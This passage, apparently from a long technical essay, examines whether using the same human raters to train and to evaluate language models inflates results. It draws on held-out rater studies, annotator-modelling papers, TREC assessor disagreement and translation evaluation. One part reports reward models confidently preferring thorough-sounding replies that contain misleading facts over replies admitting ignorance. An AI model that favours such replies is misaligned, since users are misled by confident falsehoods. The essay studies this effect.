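Vinjumur used 252 of the litigator's rulings as the test set and drew three training sets of 279 emails each from the remaining data. The first two contained the same emails, one with the litigator's labels and the other with the assessors'. The third contained emails the litigator had never ruled on, with the assessors' labels. For each set, Vinjumur trained one classifier on who had written to whom, a second on the words in the emails and a third on both.

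The litigator's labels gave no clear advantage when the classifier used only the correspondents or only the words. When it used both, the litigator's labels significantly increased the share of privileged emails it found. But the classifiers trained on the third set did best, even though the litigator had labelled none of its emails. The first two sets contained many disputed emails, which were unusual and probably harder to learn from. The choice of examples therefore mattered more here than the choice of reviewer, although the small test left wide margins of error.

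**Men and women.** A crossed design, which uses both groups' labels for training and for testing, gives a cleaner comparison. *Like trainer, like bot?* (Binns, Veale and colleagues, 2017) applied one to 100,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Ten workers had rated the toxicity of each comment on a five-level scale. For each comment that both men and women had rated, the researchers drew ten ratings at random from one group, allowing repeats, and averaged them. They trained ten simple word-based classifiers on men's ratings and ten on women's, then tested them on new comments. Their table gives the share of toxic comments that the classifiers caught. Each column uses a different group's ratings to decide which comments were toxic.

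| | Women's ratings as the test | Men's ratings as the test |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on women's ratings | 42.7% | 46.7% |
| Trained on men's ratings | 42.0% | 46.4% |

Classifiers caught 44.55% on average when tested on ratings from the group they had learned from and 44.35% when tested on the other group's, so matching the training and test groups gained 0.2 points. Changing the test group shifted the result by at least 4 points, whichever group's ratings the classifier had learned from. Testing only one classifier on both groups could easily have made that difference look like a training effect.

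The small advantage is unsurprising because the groups were so similar. Women's ratings averaged only 0.043 lower than men's on the toxicity scale, and individuals within each group disagreed by much more. Averaging ten ratings also removed much of each person's own taste before training. In the earlier formula, $\rho$ was close to 1 for these two groups, so women would have been a poor check on a model trained on men's ratings, and vice versa. The result is only weak evidence about groups that differ more, or about models that can learn subtler patterns than single words and pairs of words.

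More capable classifiers can still learn false generalizations about a group. *Towards Equal Gender Representation in the Annotations of Toxic Language Detection* (2021) reports that models associated toxic comments containing offensive words with male annotators, so when women had labelled such comments, the models misidentified them as men.

### Individual taste in newer models

Averages over groups can hide differences between individuals, and later researchers have tried to model those differences directly. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *You Are What You Annotate*, assembled eight datasets in which people had labelled the same texts differently. They gave models a learned set of numbers to represent each annotator or that annotator's past labels, and had the models predict the label that annotator had chosen. The same annotators appeared in training and testing.

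For a dataset of emotions in online comments, these representations raised accuracy from about 63% to between 64% and 70%, depending on the model and method. For hate speech, they changed accuracy by less than 2 points in either direction. The emotion dataset had about 2,360 labels per annotator and the hate speech dataset had 60, which may explain part of the difference. Adding a code for the annotator to the text, as Geva had done, reduced accuracy on both datasets. The models could therefore learn people's tastes from their labels alone, though not with every form of input.

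Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Demographics* that the representations did no better than the text alone on annotators absent from the training data. They ran a larger test with Llama 3 8B, a model with about 70 times as many parameters as BERT-base. The test covered five tasks, including rating how offensive, polite or intimate a text was. It used 147,297 labels from 2,614 annotators in the United States. They gave the model the text alone, or added the annotator's age, gender, race and education, a code identifying the annotator, or both. They repeated each setup 30 times.

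When the annotators were familiar, the personal details helped a little and the code helped much more. Adding the details to the code did not help further. When the annotators were new, nothing beyond the text made a noticeable difference. The codes could not have helped, because the model had never seen them, but the personal details could have. If, say, older people had consistently rated certain comments as ruder, the model could have applied that pattern to a new older annotator.

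Orlikowski and colleagues traced the small gain from personal details to annotators whose combination of age, gender, race and education was unique in the dataset, so the details identified them individually. Annotators with common combinations showed no consistent improvement. The researchers acknowledge that the evidence is mixed, as an earlier study found that personal details helped and annotator codes did harm. But if their result holds more widely, a developer can't assume that a second pool will have different tastes just because its members differ in age or gender.

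These experiments also show that "unseen" can refer to the annotators or to the items they label. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) uses a split in which each annotator appears in only one part of the data, while the same post may appear in several. Orlikowski's split also allowed this. All 1,500 comments in the offensiveness task were in the training data, and 1,274 of them appeared again in the test with new annotators. InstructGPT's main evaluation instead used new prompts and the same contractors. Testing how a model does with new people on new requests requires holding out both.

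A model may need only a small amount of data to adapt to a new person. *More Similar than Dissimilar* (2025), a study of speech emotion recognition, found that a model already trained on other people's ratings needed fewer than 30 labelled clips per annotator to perform about as well as with the full training set. Most of the methods it tested levelled off at about 15 to 20 clips. This fits Geva's finding that a small share of an annotator's questions quickly raised accuracy. A developer who later trains on even a modest amount of evaluation data can therefore pass a rater's taste on to the model.

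The choice of metric can also hide a poor fit. If half the annotators rate a comment 1 and the other half rate it 5, a model that predicts 3 for everyone matches the average exactly but is wrong about every annotator. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) tests its models on seen and unseen annotators with three measures. Two compare average ratings for each text, and the third compares the whole spread of ratings.

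A standard reward model predicts one score for everyone, so it can learn only the average taste in its data. Orlikowski and colleagues built their predictors the same way, and their text-only version had the same limit. In their offensiveness task, the average came from 183 people with about 50 labels each, so nobody dominated it. Anthropic's early data was spread much less evenly across crowdworkers, so an average over it would have reflected the tastes of the most prolific ones more strongly.

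None of these experiments measured the size of that effect. Orlikowski and colleagues measured how much information about annotators helped, not how much worse a text-only model performed on new annotators. Geva's scores count correct answers, so they show that training on a writer's examples helps a model answer that writer's questions, but not whether people prefer answers in a style they helped to teach. Measuring that preference requires asking held-out raters to judge the outputs of a model trained on other people's preferences.

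## Tests of language models with held-out raters

OpenAI tested InstructGPT with held-out raters. Ouyang and colleagues hired these raters from the same vendors as the roughly 40 training contractors, but without the screening test that the training contractors had to pass. The held-out raters compared outputs from GPT-3, InstructGPT and some intermediate versions with those of the largest model trained only on demonstrations.

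The held-out raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the training contractors did, and in their ratings every size of InstructGPT greatly outperformed GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues conclude that their models "aren't simply overfitting to the preferences of our training labelers", though they call the experiment preliminary. They chart each group's win rates but describe the similarity only in words, so readers have to judge from the chart how close the two groups were.

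The held-out raters' preference for InstructGPT shows that the contractors' taste can't explain all of its 85% win rate over GPT-3. If it did, raters without that taste would have chosen each model about half the time. InstructGPT also made things up less often on tasks where the answer should use only information from the prompt, 21% of the time compared with 41% for GPT-3. This too suggests a real improvement, because taste has little effect on judging whether a claim appears in a given text.

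The result does not rule out a smaller inflation. GPT-3 was also easy to beat, because it often failed to attempt the task. Two versions of a capable assistant differ less in quality, so the same effect from tastes specific to one pool of raters would make up a larger share of the measured difference between them.

### Differences between the two groups

The held-out raters agreed with one another on 77.3% of comparisons (±1.3 points), while the training contractors agreed on 72.6% (±1.5). This is surprising, because only the training contractors had passed a test of agreement with the researchers. The held-out raters may have judged easier pairs. In the earlier summarisation work, Stiennon and colleagues found that agreement ranged from about 65% for the least proficient raters on the hardest pairs to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. The held-out raters might also have relied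 on a simple cue such as length, which would raise agreement without improving their judgement.

Screening complicates the comparison of win rates too. OpenAI selected its training contractors partly for their agreement with researchers on rankings and on which texts were sensitive. It also graded the answers they wrote to sensitive prompts, and asked which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge. The held-out raters were not screened this way, so they differed from the training contractors in selection as well as role, and the effects of these differences could cancel out. Suppose InstructGPT's win rate fell by 3 points among held-out raters because they didn't share the contractors' particular tastes, but rose by 3 because unscreened raters liked long, confident answers more. The chart would show no difference between the groups.

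The two groups probably had some tastes in common because they came through the same vendors. Nineteen training contractors answered a voluntary survey, in which 22% gave their nationality as Filipino, 22% as Bangladeshi and 17% as American. About three quarters were under 35. If the vendors recruited the second group from the same labour markets, $\rho$ may have been well above zero, and the gap between the groups would understate any same-pool inflation.

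### Predicting the choices of unseen raters

Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether a reward model could predict the choices of people it had not learned from. They divided their training contractors into five groups with roughly equal amounts of data, trained a reward model on four groups and tested it on the fifth. They left out each group in turn and repeated the procedure with three random seeds.

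The reward models predicted 72.4% (±0.4) of choices by raters in their training groups and 69.6% (±0.9) of choices by raters in the group left out. An appendix to the paper reverses the two figures. The main text is almost certainly right, since there is no obvious reason for a model to predict the choices of raters it was not trained on better than those of raters it was trained on.

Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so the models were 22.4 points above chance on familiar raters and 19.6 on unfamiliar ones. The drop of 2.8 points is an eighth of the 22.4. If the two error margins are independent, the range for the drop is roughly 1.8 to 3.8 points, or 8% to 17% of the 22.4.

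Rotating the groups deals with a problem Geva and colleagues had when they held out one annotator at a time. A group whose choices are hard to predict lowers both figures here, because it is the unseen group once and one of the training groups four times.

Raters disagree, so a model that scores each response the same way for every rater can't predict every choice. If two contractors agree on 72.6% of pairs, the best such model would be right between 72.6% and 83.6% of the time. The lower limit applies if raters are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, and the upper limit applies if they split about 84 to 16 on every pair. The reward models correctly predicted 69.6% of unseen raters' choices, only about 3 points worse than using one contractor's choice to predict another's, assuming the pairs were equally hard.

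It is less clear why the models did better on familiar raters at all. With 40 contractors in five groups and one group held out, each reward model learned from about 32 people. If they contributed equally, each would supply only about 3% of the data, and a model that learned their average taste would predict their rankings hardly better than a stranger's. One possible explanation is that some contractors ranked far more answers than others. The wording of prompts may also have indicated who was rating, since contractors wrote about a fifth of the prompts in the reward-model data and some may have ranked answers to their own. It is also possible that the drop doesn't come entirely from taste. OpenAI revised its instructions during the project, so if contractors joined at different times, leaving out a group might also have left out a version of the instructions.

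The drop also excludes any preference the whole pool shared. All five groups had passed the same screening, and the contractors could ask the researchers questions in one shared chat room. If those conditions led everyone to prefer cautious answers, for example, a reward model that learned this preference from four groups would also predict the fifth better. The five-fold test therefore measures differences between individuals within pool $A$, not $b_A$.

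### From prediction to a measured gain

Accuracy on a fixed set of pairs is not the same as the gain from optimising against a reward model, but the normal model used earlier gives a rough conversion. For a pair of answers, take the difference between their reward-model scores and the difference that a rater perceives between them, including the rater's random error. If these two differences follow a joint normal distribution with mean zero and correlation $c$, the reward model and the rater pick the same answer with probability

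$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin c}{\pi}$$

An accuracy of 72.4% corresponds to a correlation of 0.65, and 69.6% to a correlation of 0.58. If both groups' ratings vary equally, a rater's average rating rises in proportion to the correlation $c$ when a policy selects answers for a high score. Unseen raters should then report about 89% of the gain that training raters do.

An 11% smaller gain would reduce InstructGPT's win rate over the demonstration-trained model from 73.4% to 71.2%, and its win rate over GPT-3 from 85% to 82.5%. Ouyang and colleagues give 95% margins of ±2 and ±3 points for the original figures. If the held-out win rates were equally precise, the differences between training and held-out raters would have margins of 2.8 and 4.2 points, which are larger than the expected drops. The held-out raters' similar preferences are therefore consistent with the reward models' poorer predictions,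 and the comparison of win rates was probably too imprecise to detect an effect of this size.

The conversion could still underestimate the inflation, because optimisation can make a rare feature common. Suppose the training raters love a closing phrase that appears in 1% of answers. Only about 2% of pairs would have the phrase in just one answer, so it could change the reward model's accuracy by at most 2 points. But an optimised policy might add the phrase to every answer, and the phrase would then influence every comparison with a baseline that lacks it. Most of InstructGPT's ranking data came from models trained on demonstrations, and only some came from policies optimised against a reward model, so the figures mainly measure accuracy on answers from before optimisation.

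### Who did the rating in other studies

Other early work on human feedback, including the summarisation models, Anthropic's assistant and OpenAI's WebGPT, used one workforce for most or all of its ratings. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained GPT-3 to search the web through a text-based browser and write answers with references, mostly to questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five".

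| Study | Raters who supplied training comparisons | Raters who judged the results |
|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Labelers from Upwork, Scale and Lionbridge | The same workforce |
| Nakano and colleagues | Contractors from Upwork and Surge AI | The training procedure for one test, new contractors for another |
| Ouyang and colleagues | About 40 contractors from Upwork and Scale AI | The same contractors, plus a held-out group |
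| Bai and colleagues | Crowdworkers from Amazon Mechanical Turk and Upwork | The same workforce |

In their work on summarisation, Stiennon and colleagues checked their labelers' judgements against their own. In the evaluations behind their main result, labelers agreed with researchers 73% of the time, as often as they agreed with one another. However, the labelers had learned the researchers' view during paid training, which showed them which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The high agreement suggests that the training worked, but comparing the two groups' judgements can't detect a preference that the researchers passed on to the labelers.

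Discussion alone can greatly increase agreement. When the researchers compared summaries independently, they agreed on about 65% of the hardest pairs and 80% of the easiest, but they agreed on about 95% of the comparisons they had discussed. The labelers could also discuss difficult comparisons in their shared chat room.

WebGPT's training data came from 56 contractors, but five of them provided about half of it. By the formula for effective pool size, the pool's average taste varied at least as much as that of 18 equal contributors. Nakano and colleagues used separate questions for the demonstrations, the reward model and reinforcement learning, but did not describe dividing people in a similar way. They also collected many comparisons to evaluate models and tune settings, then used some of these to train the reward model so they would not go to waste.

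Nakano and colleagues evaluated the finished WebGPT system's answers to the Reddit questions in two ways. In the first test, which followed the procedure for collecting training comparisons, raters preferred WebGPT's answers to those that contractors had written using the same browser 56% of the time. In the second, raters preferred WebGPT's answers to the highest-voted Reddit replies 69% of the time. For the second test, they hired new contractors who did not know the detailed criteria, because those criteria might not match what real users wanted.

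The new contractors gave WebGPT the higher win rate, but this doesn't rule out same-pool inflation, because the baseline changed along with the raters. A Reddit reply may be easier to beat than an answer from a paid contractor with a search tool. The new contractors also had much shorter instructions, and the researchers had removed the references from WebGPT's answers. Isolating the effect of the raters would have required both groups to judge the same pairs under the same instructions.

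The researchers consider the 56% figure more meaningful, partly because references make facts easier to check and partly because WebGPT and the contractors wrote in similar styles. This should cancel much of the benefit WebGPT got from imitating contractors, but it doesn't cancel the effect of selection. For each question, WebGPT wrote 64 answers and a reward model trained on the contractors' choices picked one, whereas no such model picked the contractors' own answers.

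Even modest inflation matters when a win rate is as close to 50% as WebGPT's 56% against the human writers. Selecting the best of 64 answers gave WebGPT a 68% win rate over the same model without selection, which is a Bradley-Terry rating advantage of 0.75. If 11% of that advantage came from pool-specific taste, as the conversion for InstructGPT suggests, removing it would lower the 56% to 54%. With the 22% from the earlier invented example, it would fall to 52%. Inflation is therefore more likely to overturn a claim that a model has overtaken human writers than a claim that it has improved on GPT-3.

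Bai and colleagues barely separated training from evaluation when they built Anthropic's assistant. Crowdworkers chatted with the assistant and chose between two possible replies at each turn. To compare two models, the researchers had each model write one of the replies, then added the crowdworkers' choices to the training data. They converted the resulting win rates to Elo scores, a scale devised for ranking chess players. They treated Elo scores and reward-model scores as conceptually interchangeable, with one unit of reward equal to about 174 Elo points.

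Their reward models gave fairly accurate probabilities for the crowdworkers' choices. The researchers say they can trust these probabilities to predict what other people will prefer "if they are well-represented by our crowdworker distribution". The same condition applies to their comparison of the assistant with professional writers, in which crowdworkers preferred the assistant's replies about 57% of the time. Only the assistant had learned from crowdworkers' choices, so any taste specific to that pool would favour it. The researchers advise caution about this result for a different reason, which is that it may not represent performance on real tasks.

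Anthropic's researchers provided something closer to a second pool of raters. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic did not select crowdworkers for agreement with its researchers, and it mostly let them decide what counted as helpful. When the two groups labelled about 320 of the same comparisons, they agreed only about 63% of the time. The largest reward model, which was trained to predict the crowdworkers' choices, matched those choices more often than it matched the researchers'. It matched the researchers' choices slightly more often than the crowdworkers did.

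A model trained on many crowdworkers' judgments can agree with an outsider more often than a single crowdworker does, because it averages out some of their individual errors, even if it also learns some of their shared taste. With 320 comparisons, each agreement rate has a standard error of nearly 3 points, so a slight difference could also be chance. Bai and colleagues also suspect that the sample was unrepresentative, because the reward model did several points worse on it than on the full test set.

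The researchers also tested the reward models on comparisons they had prepared themselves to assess helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The models chose the better reply 86% of the time. In three cases they were confidently wrong, each time preferring a thorough, sophisticated-sounding reply with misleading information to one that admitted ignorance. In the worst case, the preferred reply made several errors about the US presidential election, including the number of electors. The crowdworkers had instructions to reward honesty, but the researchers did not expect them to check many facts, and often saw them prefer replies with broken web links. The models may have learned from the crowdworkers to favour replies that look well researched. Another explanation is that people wrote the misleading replies, while the reward models had learned only from text from language models.

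### What newer reward-model tests hold out

Later research on reward models often tests them on new data without requiring new raters. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model? (2025)*, like several earlier papers, measures generalisation as accuracy on preference data absent from training. Each test item consists of a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected answer. The definition doesn't specify who made the choice, so a developer can satisfy it with new choices by the training raters. In OpenAI's five-fold test, that would mean reporting the 72.4% accuracy for training raters but not the 69.6% for held-out raters.

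*RMGAP* (2026) tests whether reward models can adapt to different preferences. It evaluates 24 model configurations, with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters, on prompts that state what kind of answer the user wants. In one measure, a reward model succeeds only if it scores the matching answer above three others, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Another measure checks whether the ranking stays the same when the prompt expresses the preference in different words. A good result would show that a reward model can apply a stated preference. But people often leave their preferences unstated, and the model then relies on the preferences it learned from its training raters.

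*PEBS* (2026) deals with differences between the raters themselves, particularly in how they use a scale from 0 to 100. The proposed remedy is to estimate a correction for each rater and blend it with the estimate for the group. In standard models of this type, the rater's own estimate receives a weight of

$$\omega = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + V}$$

where $\tau^2$ is the variance between raters and $V$ is the uncertainty in the estimate for this rater. If the two are equal, the rater's own data count for half. As someone supplies more ratings, $V$ shrinks and the weight approaches 1. For a person who has rated nothing, $V$ is effectively infinite and the weight is zero, so the best available prediction is still the pooled average of the training raters.

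## How a change of raters alters results by itself

The earlier formula for $G_A - G_B$ left out $u$, the part of pool $B$'s taste unrelated to pool $A$'s, because its effect is zero on average. For one particular pair of models it usually isn't zero. The two models will differ in length, tone or layout for reasons that have nothing to do with either pool, and $B$'s raters may happen to like or dislike those differences. The gap between the gains that the two pools report is then

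$$G_A - G_B = (1-\rho)\,\Delta b_A - \Delta u$$

Even if neither model learned anything from pool $A$, $\Delta b_A$ can differ from zero in the same accidental way. A rater-pool effect is a difference in results that comes from who does the rating, with the models held fixed.

If a model's win rate falls when held-out raters replace the training raters, the developer can't conclude that the model has overfitted. The new raters may like this kind of answer less, regardless of whose ratings were used to train the model. They may also like it more, which would hide overfitting.

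A change of raters can also distort comparisons over time. Suppose version 1 of an assistant beats a baseline 60% of the time with one pool of raters, and a year later version 2 beats the same baseline 63% of the time with another. If the second pool likes long answers more, and both versions write longer answers than the baseline, version 1 might have reached 63% with that pool too. The developer can't tell whether version 2 is better until the same pool has rated both.

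### Experts and crowd workers on the same comparisons

Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, analysed two public datasets in which two kinds of people had judged the same answers. In MultiPref, two crowd workers and two screened experts rated each of 10,461 comparisons between answers from six language models. The two crowd workers or the two experts often disagreed with each other, and any rule for turning such a disagreement into a single verdict is arbitrary. The main analysis therefore covers only the 2,885 comparisons on which there was agreement within each pair.

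The experts and the crowd workers disagreed on 23.6% of these comparisons. They named opposite winners on 9.2%, and on the other 14.4% one group called a tie and the other named a winner. The second dataset came from MT-Bench, a test of chat assistants, and contained verdicts from the benchmark's authors and from experts they had recruited. On 246 comparable items, these two groups disagreed on 30.5% of them and named opposite winners on 8.5% of them. Yet within each dataset, both groups ranked the six models in the same order.

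The 9.2% may not all come from differences between experts and crowd workers. If we ignore ties and assume that every rater, expert or crowd worker, independently picks the better answer 82% of the time, two raters would agree on about 70% of comparisons, close to the 73% among InstructGPT's training contractors. If two pairs of these raters each agreed on a winner, the pairs would still pick opposite winners about 9% of the time. Jha doesn't report how often two pairs of experts pick opposite winners, so the reversals alone can't show that experts and crowd workers have different preferences.

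Win rates are better evidence because they average over thousands of comparisons. Replacing the experts' labels with the crowd's changed the six models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. If each model took part in a third of the comparisons, random disagreement on individual items would produce a standard deviation of about 1 point at most, so most of the variation was systematic.

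### How often a lead would reverse

Two models swap places if the difference between their shifts exceeds the gap between them. Jha puts the standard deviation of that difference at 2.6 points. If the differences are normally distributed, a model that leads by 3 points with one pool will trail with the other with probability

$$P\left(Z > \frac{3}{2.6}\right) = P(Z > 1.15) \approx 12\%$$

where $Z$ is a standard normal variable. The same calculation gives the figures for other leads.

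| Lead with the first pool | Probability that the second pool reverses it |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 35% |
| 2 points | 22% |
| 3 points | 12% |
| 5 points | 3% |

These figures are rough. A standard deviation estimated from six models is uncertain by about a third, so the figure for a 3-point lead could be anywhere from 5% to 19%. Experts and crowd workers also probably differ more than two groups from the same vendor do, so switching between groups from one vendor may shift results less.

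Even so, the effect is large enough to make the InstructGPT result harder to interpret. The reward models predicted the preferences of unseen contractors less accurately, which implied that held-out raters would report a win rate 2 to 2.5 points lower. An ordinary change of rater pool could cause a drop of that size or offset it.

A change of raters is more likely to reorder a longer leaderboard, because it has more neighbouring pairs and usually smaller gaps between them. Jha spread different numbers of models evenly over the roughly 20-point range of win rates in MultiPref and calculated how often a change of rater pool would alter at least one model's rank.

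| Models | Gap between neighbours | Probability that at least one moves |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 points | 0.28 |
| 10 | 2.2 points | 0.86 |
| 20 | 1.1 points | 0.9997 |

With six models, each of the five neighbouring pairs has about a 6% chance of swapping. If the swaps are independent, the chance of at least one swap is a little over a quarter. With ten models, each of the nine pairs has a chance of nearly 20%.

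The gaps between neighbouring models in MultiPref were uneven, at 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points. The pair 0.8 points apart alone had a 38% chance of swapping. Across all five gaps, the same calculation gives a chance of about 0.6 that at least one model changes place, compared with 0.28 if the gaps are assumed to be even. Jha supports the lower figure with a bootstrap, which repeatedly redraws the comparisons at random and ranks the models again. At least one model moved in 28% of draws. But the bootstrap keeps the same two pools of raters, so its results centre on the shifts that actually occurred, and those shifts did not change the order. Its match with the calculation for even gaps therefore looks like a coincidence. The identical rankings were less likely than the 0.28 suggests, and the figures for longer leaderboards have no independent check.

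*Whose Gold?* is a single-author preprint that ranks only six models on each dataset. Jha trained no model on either pool's ratings, so the study measures how changing the rater pool affects results, but not whether using the same pool for training and evaluation inflates them.

Developers often validate a model judge by reporting how often it agrees with people, but that figure depends on which people they ask. Jha had two Qwen models and Google's Gemma 4 each judge 2,500 MultiPref comparisons, showing them the two answers in both orders. All three agreed more with the crowd workers than with the experts, by 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 percentage points. The Qwen model with the largest gap matched the crowd workers' verdict 53.8% of the time and the experts' 46.9%.

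Those figures leave out comparisons in which a judge changed its verdict when the answers swapped places, which happened between 24% and 45% of the time. In Jha's planned main analysis, which includes every comparison, the differences shrank to 2.6, 4.3 and 2.2 points, and two of the three confidence intervals touched zero. The cause is unclear. Jha first suspected noise in the judges' verdicts, but withdrew that explanation because the most consistent judge leaned least towards the crowd. Another possible cause is that the judges' developers had trained them on crowd workers' preferences, but Jha could not test this.

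### A panel of three

Changing the raters can have a much larger effect when the panel is small. In *Two Emojis of Difference*, Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) re-examined their own benchmark, in which eight language models summarised the emotion of a sentence in one to five emojis. Three fluent Bangla speakers rated every model's emojis for the same 290 sentences on a scale from 1 to 5, giving 6,960 ratings. The researchers then removed one rater at a time.

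| Panel | Top model | Rank of Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| All three annotators | Gemma 3 27B | 3rd |
| Without the first | Claude 3 Haiku | 1st |
| Without the second | Gemma 3 27B | 4th |
| Without the third | Mistral Large | 8th |

The winner changed in two of the three cases, although the paper's abstract claims it changed in all three. Claude 3 Haiku finished anywhere from first to last.

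Whether the eight models differed at all depends on the statistical test. The usual test compares the differences between models with the random variation in ratings, and it found a very clear effect ($F = 18.6$, $p < 10^{-16}$). This shows only that these three annotators, taken together, preferred some models to others. A claim about Bangla speakers in general requires comparing the differences between models with how much the annotators disagreed about the models, and by that test the differences were no larger than chance would produce ($F = 0.59$, $p = 0.76$). Having the same three annotators rate more sentences would not change this.

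Much of the disagreement concerned length. One annotator gave 0.33 points more for each extra emoji, another gave 0.09 more, and the third showed no clear preference. Gemma, which came first, used 4.95 emojis on average, and Grok 4 Fast, which came last, used 2.58. The first annotator's preference would put Gemma 0.78 points ahead in that person's ratings and 0.26 points ahead in the three-person average. One person's taste could therefore account for about three quarters of the 0.34-point gap between the best and worst of eight models, none of which had learned from that person.

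When Sadab and Sakhawat compared only pairs of summaries with the same number of emojis, Gemini 2.0 Flash rose from sixth place to first. Their study is close to a worst case because it covers one unusual task, the models performed similarly on it, and the annotators barely agreed with one another.

### Why rankings can hold while scores move

Researchers who evaluate search engines have studied changes of raters for decades, with more reassuring results. In TREC, a series of search evaluations run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an assessor writes a topic and marks which documents are relevant to it. In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, Voorhees (2000) tested what happens when other people make those judgements. For each topic in one year's collection, two more assessors marked a sample of the same documents.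 NIST used 14 assessors in all.

The assessors disagreed a great deal. Of the sampled documents that either the original assessor or a given second assessor called relevant, the two agreed on only 42% to 49%. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* (2012) notes that the sample overrepresented relevant documents, and estimates this overlap at 30% to 35% across all the judged documents.

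The search systems nevertheless kept nearly the same order. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite order, so it is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. NIST reports a mean τ of 0.938 between rankings from different sets of judgements, so on average only about 3% of pairs changed places. Results were similar with other queries, measures and types of assessor.

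The systems' absolute scores did change with the assessor. To see how both can happen, write the score that assessor $P$'s judgements give to system $s$ as

$$m_{sP} = q_s + c_P + t_{sP}$$

where $q_s$ is the system's quality, $c_P$ is the assessor's general leniency and $t_{sP}$ is any particular liking for what this system returns. Subtracting one system's score from another's removes $c_P$, however large it is. The order changes only if the difference in $t_{sP}$ outweighs the difference in quality.

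Raters can differ greatly in leniency. The *Overview of the TREC 2022 NeuCLIR Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2023) describes a test of search across languages in which a second assessor also labelled some of the documents that the official assessor had labelled. For the Chinese topics, the official labels put 338 documents in the highest grade, and the second assessor gave only 20 of them that grade. Scores that reward finding top-grade documents would change under the second assessor's labels even if the ranking of the systems stayed the same.

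The particular likings, $t_{sP}$, shrink when many people share the work. The TREC assessors divided up about 50 topics, so each assessor's taste affected only part of each system's score, whereas in the emoji study each annotator's taste affected every sentence. In *Philosophy of IR Evaluation*, Voorhees therefore treats only comparisons between systems on the same collection as meaningful, not the absolute scores.

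Win rates benefit less from this cancellation. A rater's leniency already cancels out when they compare two answers, so if a win rate shifts systematically when the raters change, the cause is a difference in taste or skill. The search results also come mostly from automatic systems that had learned nothing from the assessors. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* warns that a change of assessor may matter more where people did much of the work to produce the results, including by training classifiers. This applies to a language model trained on ratings.

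### A newer search collection

*Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (Parry, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025) repeated Voorhees's experiment on the 2019 TREC Deep Learning collection, which developers have used heavily to compare neural search systems. Eight retrieval researchers rejudged documents for its 43 topics, with two researchers per topic. They had only short queries, with no description of what the user wanted. For a query asking whether Charles de Gaulle airport is in the main part of Paris, one researcher accepted documents that only placed the airport near the city, while the other rejected most documents that lacked travel details.

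Rankings based on the new judgements had a mean τ of 0.88 with the official ranking, so about 6% of pairs switched order. Most absolute scores fell. Systems that used large language models, or had learned from them, changed rank more than the rest, and runs in which GPT-4o reordered keyword search results dropped significantly.

Parry and colleagues think the GPT-4o runs' drop is more likely to come from the model's sensitivity to the order in which it receives the documents than from overfitting, since the same model held its rank better when a stronger search supplied them. They do raise overfitting as a possibility for the collection as a whole, whose official judgements developers had reused for years. The new judgements showed that the runs' standing depended on the assessors, but not why.

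The researchers also treated their own judgements as if a search system had produced them, and scored them against the official ones. The best combination reached 0.81 out of 1, and the leading systems scored between 0.78 and 0.80. A system that scored well above 0.81 would match the official assessors more closely than other competent people do, which would suggest that it had been fitted to those assessors' opinions.

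### Professional translators and crowd workers

The TREC assessors all had experience judging documents. Rankings are less stable when one pool of raters can see errors that the other misses. Freitag, Foster and colleagues found this in machine translation in *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021). They took ten translations of each test set from a 2020 competition, some by people and some by machines. Crowd workers and professional translators scored them on the same scale from 0 to 6, with the surrounding document in view.

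| Average score | Crowd workers | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| English to German, best human translation | 5.31 | 5.16 |
| English to German, best machine translation | 5.11 | 3.95 |
| Chinese to English, best human translation | 5.09 | 4.34 |
| Chinese to English, best machine translation | 5.11 | 4.03 |

For English to German, the crowd and the professionals ranked only 3 of the 45 pairs of translations in opposite order, but the professionals saw a gap between the best human and the best machine six times as large as the crowd did. For Chinese to English, they disagreed on 17 of the 45 pairs. The crowd ranked a machine first and one of the two human translations seventh, while the professionals ranked both human translations at the top. With about 2,000 crowd ratings for each translation, a difference of 0.02 between crowd scores is probably just random error. A developer relying on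 the crowd could have concluded that machines translated as well as people.

Three professionals scored each segment but only one crowd worker did, so the professionals' averages were more precise. The extra precision can't explain why the professionals scored every machine translation about a point lower.

The crowd also seems to have had a preference that the professionals did not share. For one German version, the researchers asked linguists to paraphrase an existing translation as freely as possible. The professionals ranked this version third, above every machine translation, but the crowd ranked it fifth. Freitag and colleagues attribute this to crowd workers' preference for literal translations, which are easier to check. Professionals would mark down a literal system whether or not its developer had trained it on the crowd's ratings.

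For each language pair, a separate group of six professionals marked individual errors in the same translations. Their rankings almost matched those of the professionals who gave overall scores, except that two adjacent entries swapped places for German and one tie was broken for English. In this case, changing the individuals and even the rating method affected the rankings much less than changing the kind of rater.

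Earlier research had supported using crowd workers to judge translations, but *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) notes that this research covered older and weaker systems. Anyone can see that a garbled translation is worse. As systems improve, the remaining errors become harder to notice and the gaps between systems narrow, so the result depends more on who the raters are. The same caution applies to the narrow wins over human writers that raters gave WebGPT and Anthropic's early assistant, at 56% and 57%. Different raters could have reversed either result, even if neither model had picked up any habits from the people who trained it.

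## What new raters still share with the old ones

Developers often give held-out raters the same interface, instructions and screening as the training raters. This makes the two groups easier to compare, but if the procedure leads people to favour certain answers, both groups will favour them. This preference is part of the shared bias, $h$, in the decomposition of a rating, so it cancels when developers compare the two groups' results. Mistakes that most people make under any procedure also cancel.

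### The rating format

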